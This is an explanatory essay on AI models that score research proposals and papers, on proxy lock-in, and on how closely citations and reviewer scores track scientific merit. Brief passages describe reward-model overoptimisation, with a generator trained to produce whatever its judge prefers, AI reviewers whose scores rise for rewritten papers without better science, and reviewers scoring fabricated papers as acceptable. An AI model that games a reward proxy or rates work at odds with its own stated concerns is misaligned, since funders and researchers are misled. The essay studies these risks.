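# AI judges of scientific merit and the risk of proxy lock-in

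## AI judges of research and the argument about proxy lock-in

An AI judge of research is a language model that scores, ranks or compares research papers, grant proposals or research ideas. Funders and conferences are trying them because researchers now submit more work than experts have time to read, and some AI developers use them to train other models to propose research. A judge can fail obviously by giving a bad proposal a good score. Proxy lock-in is a slower failure that begins when a judge rewards something that merely tends to accompany good research, and people base decisions on its scores. After some years, researchers, records and standards have all adjusted to the proxy, so few people can notice the mistake or undo it.

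A funder might receive 1,000 proposals and have money for 40. One Spanish foundation's health programme had the same ratio in 2026, when it drew 800 proposals and funded 32, according to CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* (2026). Funders usually choose by peer review. Researchers in the same field read and score each proposal, on a scale of 1 to 6 at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public funder, and a panel then considers those scores when ranking the proposals. At three reviews per proposal, the funder would need 3,000 reviews. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) puts the refusal rate for UKRI's review requests at nine in ten, and at that rate the funder would have to send 30,000 invitations. This workload probably helps explain why UKRI included AI-assisted assessment in the list of eight reforms discussed in Salmon's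 *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026).

So the funder turns to a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict how text continues, then trained further to follow instructions. Staff give it each proposal along with the assessment criteria and ask for a score. They drop the 300 lowest-scoring proposals and send the other 700 to human reviewers. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona did something similar in its 2023 call for health research proposals, with humans checking every rejection. In *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the European Research Council forbids its reviewers to ask an AI system for any assessment of merit.

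The funder wants the number to reflect scientific merit, meaning whether the research is sound, original and important. Nobody can measure merit directly, and even hindsight is a poor guide, since a reasonable project can still fail. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, give the example of a vaccine project that collapses over unexpected side effects. The funder therefore uses proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for merit, such as reviewers' scores and citation counts. A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that list it among the work they draw on.

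### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge gives each item a score. Thelwall and colleagues tested six downloadable models this way on 2,267 proposals to two UK research councils, asking up to ten times per proposal with slightly different wording and averaging the answers. Four scores of 4 and one of 5, for example, average 4.2, which suggests a proposal slightly better than one that scores 4 every time. The models' scores were higher than those of human reviewers and varied less. In one engineering call, the human reviewers averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while the best model averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. A cut-off of 4 taken from the human scale would pass almost every proposal, so only the order of the models' scores is useful.

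A judge that compares two items does not need a scoring scale. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, prefer this design for research ideas, arguing that no universal standard exists for scoring one idea alone and that choosing between two is easier. Our funder's 1,000 proposals make 499,500 possible pairs, too many to compare them all in practice, so the funder would compare each proposal with a sample of the others and rank the proposals by the share of comparisons they win.

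Either of these judges can work from instructions alone, but can also be trained on examples of what won in the past. La Caixa's developers trained three models on the full texts of earlier proposals and their reviewers' scores, then had the models sort new proposals into a bottom, middle and top class. The models relied on statistical resemblance to past cases and had no criteria of their own, so the foundation warned its human checkers that an unusually innovative proposal might land in the bottom class because it was unusual. Tong and colleagues trained their system, Scientific Judge, to compare papers, using 720,341 pairs matched by field and date and labeled by which paper had drawn more citations. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses the record of what fields published, and in which tier of journal, as its training signal.

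Finally, some judges write a full review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that take a paper as a PDF and return a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and a rating. Authors and editors can dispute specific points in a written review, which they can't do with a bare number. But the rating may not reflect what the review says. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an adversarial test in which some AI reviewers raised integrity concerns about fabricated papers and still gave them acceptance-level scores.

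### Measuring a judge, and training with one

Suppose the funder tests its judge on ten pairs of old papers whose citation counts it knows, and the judge picks the more-cited paper in eight. Its pairwise accuracy is 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a test of 1,000 pairs, the best version of Scientific Judge reached 82.7%. Such figures depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Picking the more-cited paper is easy when the counts are 300 and 2, but nearly a matter of chance when they are 11 and 9. Tong and colleagues built their data from pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. Pairwise accuracy also measures only how well the judge predicts the proxy, citations, and not whether the more-cited paper was better.

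Rank correlation compares two whole orderings. It runs from −1 (exact reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). For *n* items without ties, the common version, Spearman's rho, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the gap between an item's two ranks. Say a panel ranks five proposals A, B, C, D, E. If the judge's order is B, A, C, E, D, then four proposals are one place off, the squared gaps add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the judge's order is B, D, C, A, E, the squared gaps add up to 14 and ρ falls to 0.3. The judge still agrees with the panel about the worst proposal, but the panel's favourite has slid to fourth.

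Real figures for grants are nearer the lower example. The best model in Thelwall and colleagues' study had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a model with that correlation would pick the higher-rated of two random proposals about 59 times in 100. Individual reviewers correlated with each other at only 0.24. The model's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, and this is the fair figure to compare with 0.24, because an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. By that measure the model was somewhat worse than a human reviewer, though it had seen only two sections of each proposal.

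An AI judge that sorts people's submissions can also serve as a reward model, which means its scores are used to train another model. Tong and colleagues used Scientific Judge this way to train an idea generator called Scientific Thinker. Given a paper, Scientific Thinker produces a group of follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons, and an idea that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce ideas like the winners. Nobody runs experiments or has experts read the ideas during this process, so Scientific Thinker learns to produce whatever Scientific Judge prefers.

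### What counts as lock-in

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use "lock-in" to mean a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs stays dominant while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. Proxy lock-in applies this idea to measurement. It occurs when decisions based on a proxy have changed research and its records so much that the proxy becomes hard to recognize as faulty, or hard to replace.

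Proxy lock-in can occur without AI judges. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One works on a language with few speakers and no established dataset, while the other works on English and already has data and preliminary results. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible. But if readiness keeps deciding the competition, the small language "stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before", and each new panel finds more evidence that projects on it are unready.

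Bias is different from proxy lock-in, although it can start it. In 1997 Wennerås and Wold found that women who applied for Swedish medical fellowships had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. As Sandström and Thelwall recount, the finding rested on measures of productivity that were independent of the reviewers' scores. This independence made the bias detectable. If such panels had already spent many years deciding who got a laboratory, and therefore who published, the publication lists would have tended to agree with the panels, and the same bias would have been much harder to see.

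If two equally careful reviewers give a proposal 3 and 5, averaging more reviews will reduce the random error, and next year's errors need not favour the same people. Lock-in requires an error that repeats. This is one reason it matters whether a single model reads all 1,000 proposals, since it could make the same error throughout.

Changes of fashion are harder to separate from lock-in, because scientists do revise what they admire and often should. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less accurate, and overtook it only after further development. A fashion can change as long as someone can still develop the unfashionable idea and show results. Under lock-in, the idea gets no funding, so no one produces the results that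 would count in its favour.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting AI judges to produce proxy lock-in runs as follows.

1. AI judges learn proxies, because nobody has training examples labelled with merit itself.
2. Their scores respond to surface features: properties of a text or its author that can change while the scientific content stays the same.
3. Once the scores decide who gets funded or published, people and machines optimise them.
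4. The selected work feeds back into later standards, and into the data from which later judges learn.
5. The result is hard to reverse.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true. The first is false where a machine can check the research directly, as a proof checker does with a formal proof, and it matters little wherever a proxy follows merit closely.

The second premise can be tested by experiment. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper and its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points without improving the science. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), all four AI reviewers scored AI-written proposals about a point above human-written ones for the same ideas. These results hold for particular models and prompts, and a better judge might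 not respond the same way.

People will optimise a score only if they can guess what raises it and find that easier than doing better research. Hullman thinks they generally will, but she disagrees with Baumann and colleagues, who want AI reviewers kept out of use until they can't easily be gamed. She replies that no such reviewer is coming, because scientific quality does not reduce to a small set of stable proxies, and that developers should instead state what each signal measures, what it misses and how authors are likely to adapt. For machines, the third premise does not depend on guesses about motives, because training against a reward model is itself optimisation. Such training risks overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to track has stopped improving.

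La Caixa's plans show how the fourth premise could come true through routine retraining. The foundation intends to retrain its models every year on the latest call. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the examples of weak proposals to include some that were discarded at the AI-assisted step and so never received a peer-review score. They rely on human experts to curate those data. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes a hypothetical extreme in which AI systems write, review, accept and cite papers in a closed loop. A funder could break the loop by training only on proposals that people had assessed independently.

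The most explicit argument for the fifth premise is a mathematical model by Liu and colleagues. In it, authors choose between exploratory work and work aimed at acceptance, and reviewers choose between checking carefully and relying on signals of merit that are quick to assess. An author gains little by switching to exploration when most reviewers rely on these signals, and careful checking takes a reviewer more effort when most submissions are aimed at acceptance, because they add to the reviewing load. Under certain conditions, this arrangement and the better one, exploratory work with careful review, are both stable, and neither side has reason to leave the worse one on its own. Temporary support for careful review can then return the community to the better arrangement permanently. The model's numbers are illustrative, so it shows that such a trap is possible but doesn't estimate how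 close any real field is to one.

The argument depends on five premises. Someone who gives each a four-in-five chance, given the ones before it, should give all five together about a one-in-three chance. But the argument matters even if only some of its premises hold. If the first three hold and the fourth fails, the funder has a judge that applicants can game, which is a real problem, but the funder can end it by changing the judge.

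There is also a reasonable argument that AI judges would reduce science's existing dependence on prestige and citation counts. Thelwall (2025), in *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models*, finds that AI scores equal or surpass citation-based indicators in most important respects. They mostly correlate better with experts' scores, and they cover more fields and more recent years. A model can read a proposal without the applicant's name or university, as la Caixa's models do. The funder can also run it again on an altered copy to see what changed the score, which a busy panel would not agree to do. Human reviewers, after all, produced the Swedish scores, and human panels would leave the small language unstudied. However, Thelwall does not think the models measure quality, and he expects some authors to oversell their abstracts to get higher scores. Much also depends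 on a model's training data. La Caixa's own reviewers asked whether a model that never sees an applicant's gender or mother tongue might still discriminate by them, if they had influenced the human scores it was trained on.

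## What citations and reviewer scores measure

The importance of the first premise depends on how closely citation counts and reviewers' scores follow merit. Researchers were testing both proxies long before language models could read a paper. Almost all the data come from fields where citations and publications already affected careers, so nobody has observed either proxy where it went entirely unrewarded.

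Merit has three parts. Research is sound when its methods and evidence support its conclusions. It is original when it adds an idea, method or result that the field did not have. It is important when it lets other people learn or do something that matters. A careful repetition of a famous experiment can be sound and important without being original. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), groups of academics who try to define research quality usually name these three parts and tend to leave out citations.

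Most assessments then combine the three parts into one number, so the score depends on how much weight each part gets. Suppose two reviewers both give a paper 9 out of 10 for soundness, 4 for originality and 5 for importance. If one reviewer gives soundness half the weight and splits the rest evenly, the paper gets 6.75. If the other gives originality half the weight and splits the rest evenly, it gets 5.5.

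### Citations

Researchers often cite work because they have used it, so a citation count should be most informative about a paper's importance to other researchers. Even then it is an indirect measure, because authors also cite papers as background, to refute them, or because they know the people who wrote them. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that authors choose citations mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality*, list features that correlate with citation counts but have no bearing on the science, such as the length of a paper's title and whether it contains a colon. Authors also sometimes misreport what they cite, and a raw count gives those citations the same credit as accurate ones. Chen and Teplitskiy (2025),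 in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, analysed about 13 million pairs of citing and cited sentences and found that authors were more faithful to recent papers and to papers close to their own topic.

The largest comparison with expert opinion comes from the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national exercise used to allocate about £2 billion a year in university funding. Its assessors give each piece of work one to four stars for "originality, significance and rigour". Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, compared the provisional grades of 87,739 journal articles with their citation counts, adjusted for field and year. The rank correlation was positive in all 34 fields, ranging from 0.02 to 0.57. Chemistry, physics, biology and medicine had the highest values and the arts and humanities the lowest, with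 mathematics in between at 0.35. Roughly, the more-cited of two random articles is also the better-graded one about 70 times in 100 at a correlation of 0.57, and 51 times in 100 at 0.02.

In every field, even the 25 most-cited articles included at least one with fewer than four stars. Eleven of the 34 panels let assessors look at citation data when they disagreed, which would raise the correlation between citations and grades. But universities submitted what they thought was their best work, which probably lowered the correlation by narrowing the range of quality. Since each article received a single grade, the comparison can't show which aspects of merit citations were correlated with.

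A more direct test of soundness is whether a result replicates, meaning that it reappears when the study is run again. Three large projects had rerun experiments from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that, among 80 of these papers, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. Citations that acknowledged the failure don't explain the gap, because they made up only 12% of the citations that came after a failed replication. Before the replications, experts had bet on which results would replicate, and the papers they doubted also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though they cannot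 test this with their data.

Eighty papers is a small sample, and citation counts are so uneven that a few famous papers can greatly change an average. Dougherty and Horne examined 190 replication attempts, 80 of them successful, and found that citations did not predict success in either direction. The data favoured "no relation" by about 13 to 1. They also examined 45,144 psychology and neuroscience articles whose statistics a program had recalculated. About one article in eight contained an error that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. These articles had slightly more citations than the rest, 52 against 47 on average, but citations no longer predicted errors after adjusting for the year, the subfield and the number of tests in each article.

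At least one field shows the opposite pattern. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* estimates that reproducible models received about 30% more citations among papers from 2013 to 2020. It is therefore doubtful that unsound work attracts more citations in general. It is much safer to claim only that, in psychology, a paper's citation count barely predicts whether its findings will hold up.

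Citations probably decline after a paper fails to replicate, but not by much. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy saw no significant change after the replications came out. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied a larger sample of 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated an average decline of 14%. At that rate, a paper that would otherwise have collected 100 more citations would still collect 86.

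Citation counts can undervalue original papers if they cover only the first few years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant journals. They applied this measure to research articles from 2001 in Web of Science, a large citation database. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% in the long run, but less likely to be there in the first few years. Their citation counts also varied more, and they tended to appear in less-cited journals. The finding concerns only one measurable kind of originality, since a paper can have an unusual reference list without containing a new idea. Still, the counting period matters when training an AI judge on citations, because a judge trained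 on early counts would learn to undervalue this kind of work.

### Reviewers' scores

A reviewer can consider all three parts of merit, including soundness, which citations mostly miss. But reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has measured this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in the 2014 experiment, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Committees choosing at random at the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on about 37%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

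The 2021 experiment was larger and had almost the same result. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that decisions differed on 203 of 882 papers (23%), compared with 35% expected by chance. As before, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the review had been repeated. If close calls that could reasonably have gone either way count as agreement, the disagreement falls to 16%.

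The two committees disagreed about most of the top papers, which should worry a funder. They picked 29 and 25 of the 882 papers for prominent talks, and only three papers were on both lists. Each list was about 3% of submissions, close to the 4% of proposals that our funder can support. If grant panels behave similarly, a second panel would replace most of the 40 winners. The comparison isn't exact, because the choice of talks also depended on what would interest a broad audience.

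Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement came from. They split each score into three terms,

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *f*ᵢ is the part of paper *i*'s score that all reviewers share, *b*ⱼ is how generous reviewer *j* is in general, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of the three terms came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for generosity, the shared part therefore makes up 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or half, of the variation in scores. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used a related method on 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The shared part ranged from 38% to 58% depending on the year, and there was no robust trend in how often two committees would disagree. These are statistical estimates, and when Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment,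 it made committees look somewhat more consistent than they were.

Both analyses call the shared part quality, which is an overstatement because reviewers can also share a prejudice. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, and so agree perfectly but are wrong. They also argue that, if some errors are unavoidable, it may be better for reviewers to make them inconsistently, so that no particular type of paper is always rejected. A single AI judge would remove this accidental protection.

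The 2014 scores were poor predictors of which papers had become influential seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers also attract more citations.

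Grant reviewers did better in Li and Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015), which followed more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The relationship held after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's publication record, past grants and institution, so the reviewers were doing more than recognising successful people.

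This is the best evidence that review scores predict something, but most of it tests one proxy against another. Grant reviewers and the researchers who later cite the results belong to the same community, and if both favour fashionable topics, scores will predict citations even where neither reflects merit. This objection applies less to patents. But citations, publications and patents mostly measure uptake and output, so a funder could see all three rise with the scores and still not know whether the findings were true. Li and Agha also had outcomes only for grants that the NIH funded, so they could not measure the results of rejected proposals, where a panel's worst mistakes would be.

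Gao and Xiao (2026) provide some new evidence on soundness in finance research. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, they had AI agents rebuild the data behind 324 papers and re-estimate each paper's main claim under many defensible choices of sample, outcome and method, typically 192 combinations. On average, only 25% of the combinations kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result. This share was 8 percentage points higher for papers in the top journals than for papers in journals outside two standard lists, so selection by reviewers and editors seems to carry a little information about soundness. But journal rank was not a clear predictor once Gao and Xiao included all the papers' other characteristics, such as the strength of the published statistics and whether the authors had shared their data or code.

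Reviewers seem weakest at judging originality. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals got systematically lower scores. Random assignment rules out harsher reviewers as the explanation, but the low scores may still have been correct, because highly novel projects may be more likely to fail. A funder that wants a few large successes should still be concerned, because Wang and colleagues found that novel papers are riskier but also more likely to eventually become top-cited.

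### Two hard cases

In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper that linked the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella to autism. The link was false, and the journal eventually retracted the paper. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues mention it, along with the original report of cold fusion, as an example of work that became highly cited for negative reasons. Citation counts would rank it far above most sound research on vaccines. The paper was important in that it had consequences, but a paper should not score higher on a measure of merit because others had to refute it.

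Leaving out citations that criticise the paper would correct the count for a notorious case, where nearly everyone knows about the flaw, but would do little for the ordinary unsound paper. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that about seven in eight citations of failed findings do not mention the failure. Reviewers' scores would not have helped with the vaccine paper either. It had passed peer review, and reviewers who see only a manuscript have little chance of noticing false data.

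Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A citation count in 1886 would have ranked the founding paper of genetics near the bottom. That ranking would have been fair if importance means actual use, because hardly anyone was building on the work yet. But the experiments were as sound and original in 1866 as they were in 1900, and a proxy that depends on other people noticing the work cannot measure either quality until they do.

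According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, very few psychology papers attract many citations after the usual counting periods have ended, and the paper treats an early lack of citations as a sign of a lasting lack of interest. That is reasonable for predicting citations but much weaker as evidence about merit, because we only know about the neglected papers that someone eventually rediscovered. In citation data, a sound and original paper that nobody picked up looks the same as a dull one.

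### What can serve as ground truth

Developers who test an AI judge need ground truth, meaning answers they treat as correct. Citations and reviewer scores are both reasonable choices. More-cited articles had better grades in every REF field, NeurIPS committees did clearly better than chance, and NIH grants with better scores produced more. Many of the errors in these proxies are random and cancel out in large numbers, which is why a department's average citation count can be useful in fields where the count for one article is not. A judge trained on hundreds of thousands of examples gets a similar benefit. Systematic errors, such as slow recognition of novel work, do not cancel out, so the judge will learn them too.

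Critics of the proxies also have no direct measure of merit. Replication comes closest to measuring soundness directly, but there is no single criterion for whether a study has replicated. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers and judged the results by thirteen criteria. By the most common criterion, statistical significance in the original direction, 49% of the papers replicated. Across all thirteen, the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

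Other tests of soundness also give different answers. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared three: whether a claim held up with new data, when others repeated the original analysis, and under alternative analyses of the same data. The correlations between them were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, although the way the project chose claims for testing probably distorted one of these. If soundness alone has several parts that are only weakly correlated, we are far from being able to measure merit with a single number.

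You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue that a human review score is "not a gold label for truth", because reviewers rarely have time to check what they read. In their mathematical model, a score equals true merit plus an error, and the error shrinks as reviewers verify more. The correlation between score and merit is then

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*),

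where *q* is the share of verification and *r* is the variance of the unchecked error divided by the variance of merit. If the two variances are equal and reviewers verify a fifth of what matters, ρ is 0.78. If they verify half, it is 0.89. The model has no data behind it and assumes that errors are unrelated to merit. If reviewers mark down original work because it is original, that assumption fails and the true correlation is lower.

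Noise in the scores also limits how well any judge can do on a test. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the average scores of the two committees correlated at 0.59. Under standard assumptions about measurement error, a judge that captured exactly what the two committees' scores had in common would correlate with either committee at only √0.59, or about 0.77. Individual experts' ratings also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their ratings was between 0.59 and 0.74, depending on the treatment of outliers, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to select new ideas. The new ideas seemed better at first, but the gain disappeared once the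 analysis adjusted for the change in the researchers' ratings of the repeated idea.

Ground truth for an AI judge, then, has to be narrower than merit, and it should differ for each part of merit. For soundness, it can be the result of a check, such as a replication, a rerun of the code or a verified proof. For importance, it can be long-term use by others, provided that someone reads the citing papers. Originality is harder. Experts can compare a paper with earlier work, but they may mark it down for being unfamiliar, so their scores need to be checked against what novel projects later achieved.

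## Judges trained to predict citations

Developers train judges on citations mainly because training requires many labelled examples, and citation counts provide them for millions of papers at almost no cost. They generally admit that citations are a noisy measure. They are also continuing an older line of work, since researchers were forecasting citations long before language models could read an abstract.

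### Forecasts before language models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCIIMPACT*, describe predictors from the late 2000s that used facts available around the time of publication, such as the authors' past record. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, instead extrapolated from a paper's own first years of citations. They assumed that papers with citations attract more of them, that interest fades with age, and that papers differ in "fitness", meaning how strongly the research community responds to them. Under these assumptions, the number of citations a paper has collected *t* years after publication is

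*c*(*t*) = *m*(e^(*λ*Φ(*x*)) − 1), with *x* = (ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*.

Here *λ* is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, *μ* sets how soon its citations peak, and *σ* sets how slowly they fade. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which climbs from 0 towards 1 as the paper ages, and *m* is a constant set at 30. The lifetime total, with Φ at 1, is therefore 30(e^*λ* − 1), or about 52 citations for a paper with *λ* = 1 and about 192 for *λ* = 2. Doubling the fitness from 1 to 2 nearly quadruples the total because each citation makes the next one more likely.

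To test the model, Wang, Song and Barabási fitted the curve to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s, then predicted a range for each paper's citation count at year 30. The true count fell within the range for 93.5% of the papers. They wrote that novelty and importance have too many subjective dimensions to quantify, so they treated fitness as a measure of the community's response to a paper, not of its merit. The model also can't account for delayed recognition. They give the example of work by the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi, whose citations rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged. Because the model needs five years of citations, it can't help a funder choose among proposals.

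In 2021 James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published DELPHI, a machine-learning system meant to spot important biotechnology papers early. In a blinded retrospective test covering 1980 to 2014, it identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies. This result covers only known successes and doesn't show how many ordinary papers DELPHI would also have flagged. MIT Media Lab's *Scaling Science* presents the system as a remedy for bias in funding and recognition, which favour a few journals and research groups. DELPHI was supposed to find good work that they overlook. Weis told MIT News that tracking how ideas spread early on could predict how likely they were to "go viral".

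Critics responded quickly. Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* reports that DELPHI used 29 indicators, mainly citation numbers and the authors' networks, and collects several of the critics' objections. Andreas Bender, who directs an innovation campus in Berlin, expected DELPHI to carry existing academic biases into the future. Julia Gala de Pablo of the University of Tokyo did not want software like this to analyse her Hispanic-sounding female name for funding decisions. Daniel Koch of King's College London objected to the target, arguing that a system that defines impact by citations optimises "scientific self-reference".

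Language models weaken the first of these objections but not the last. A model that reads only a paper's text has no direct access to the authors' names or networks, and it can make a prediction before anyone has cited the paper. *From Words to Worth* (Zhao et al., 2024) used a language model this way for newly published papers, but the training target was still a form of citation impact.

### How Scientific Judge learns

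Scientific Judge, the pairwise judge introduced earlier, is the largest such effort so far. Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers posted through the end of 2024 on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. They paired papers from the same narrow subject category and a similar date, and kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they would drop a pair with 100 and 80 citations because the gap is only 20%. This produced the 720,341 training pairs, of which 83% are in physics and only 2% are in the mixed group that contains quantitative biology, economics and statistics.

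The judge receives the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and must pick the one with more citations. It writes out its reasoning, then answers A or B. During training it makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 for the right letter and 0 for the wrong one. The training program scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward of the eight and dividing by their standard deviation. If six attempts are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The program then adjusts the model to make the attempts with positive scores more likely. The reward depends only on the letter, so a bad argument that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a good one.

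Language models often favour whichever option comes first. Tong and colleagues therefore show the judge every test pair twice, with the papers swapped the second time, and count the pair as correct only if the judge is right both times. Under this rule, guessing at random scores 25% on average (½ × ½), and always picking the first paper scores zero.

However, a score above 25% does not show that a judge knows anything about citations. A judge that always picks the paper whose title comes first alphabetically gives the same answer in both orders, so it scores about 50% without knowing anything about citations. The smallest model that Tong and colleagues trained went from 5.3% to 61.9%, but much of that gain could come from learning to answer consistently. Its final score is only about 12 points higher than that of the alphabetical rule.

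The best version scored far higher, at 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 81.6% without this training. The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The trained judge was ahead in mathematics and physics, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was ahead in computer science. So the training raised a fairly small open model from 69.7% to the level of a much stronger general one, but it didn't clearly add anything the stronger model lacked.

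High scores on old papers could come partly from memory. A model trained on thousands of later papers praising a method can predict that the original paper was highly cited without judging its abstract. Tong and colleagues therefore tested the judge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, and it scored 83.1%. On the 194 pairs from September to December, published after the underlying model's release, training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. This is good evidence that the judge can predict citations for papers it has not seen.

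But the 2025 test measures only early success. Tong and colleagues collected the citation counts in July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. In computer science and physics, they required the two papers in each pair to differ by at least 32 citations, so every winner had at least that many by then. Very few papers are cited that often so soon. Novel papers tend to gather citations slowly, as the earlier evidence on unusual combinations of journals showed, so a test like this leaves most of them out or counts them as losers.

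The judge also had more trouble with biology, which matters for a health funder. On 160 pairs of biology preprints it scored 70.6%, up from 65.0% before training, although the citation gaps within pairs were large, with a median of 134.

### Merit or popularity

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on two measures it had not trained on. It picked the paper with the higher average reviewer score in 88.5% of 611 pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. It also picked the paper with the higher Altmetric attention score in 86.3% of 599 pairs. That score is a weighted count of mentions in social media, news, blogs, patents and policy documents. Tong and colleagues conclude that the judge has learned a broadly general part of scientific taste.

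Both tests used easy pairs. For ICLR, Tong and colleagues removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest by average rating. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, about the difference between an 8 and a 2. Even the untrained model picked the better-rated paper 76.8% of the time. The papers in each Altmetric pair had to differ by at least 96 points.

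The transfer has two possible explanations. The judge may have learned to recognise merit, if merit drives citations, reviewers' scores and online attention alike. Or it may have learned to recognise fashionable topics, which also attract citations, interested reviewers and posts on social media. The Altmetric result makes the second explanation harder to dismiss, because training on citations raised accuracy by 8.2 points on a score that Tong and colleagues say measures attention and not scientific quality.

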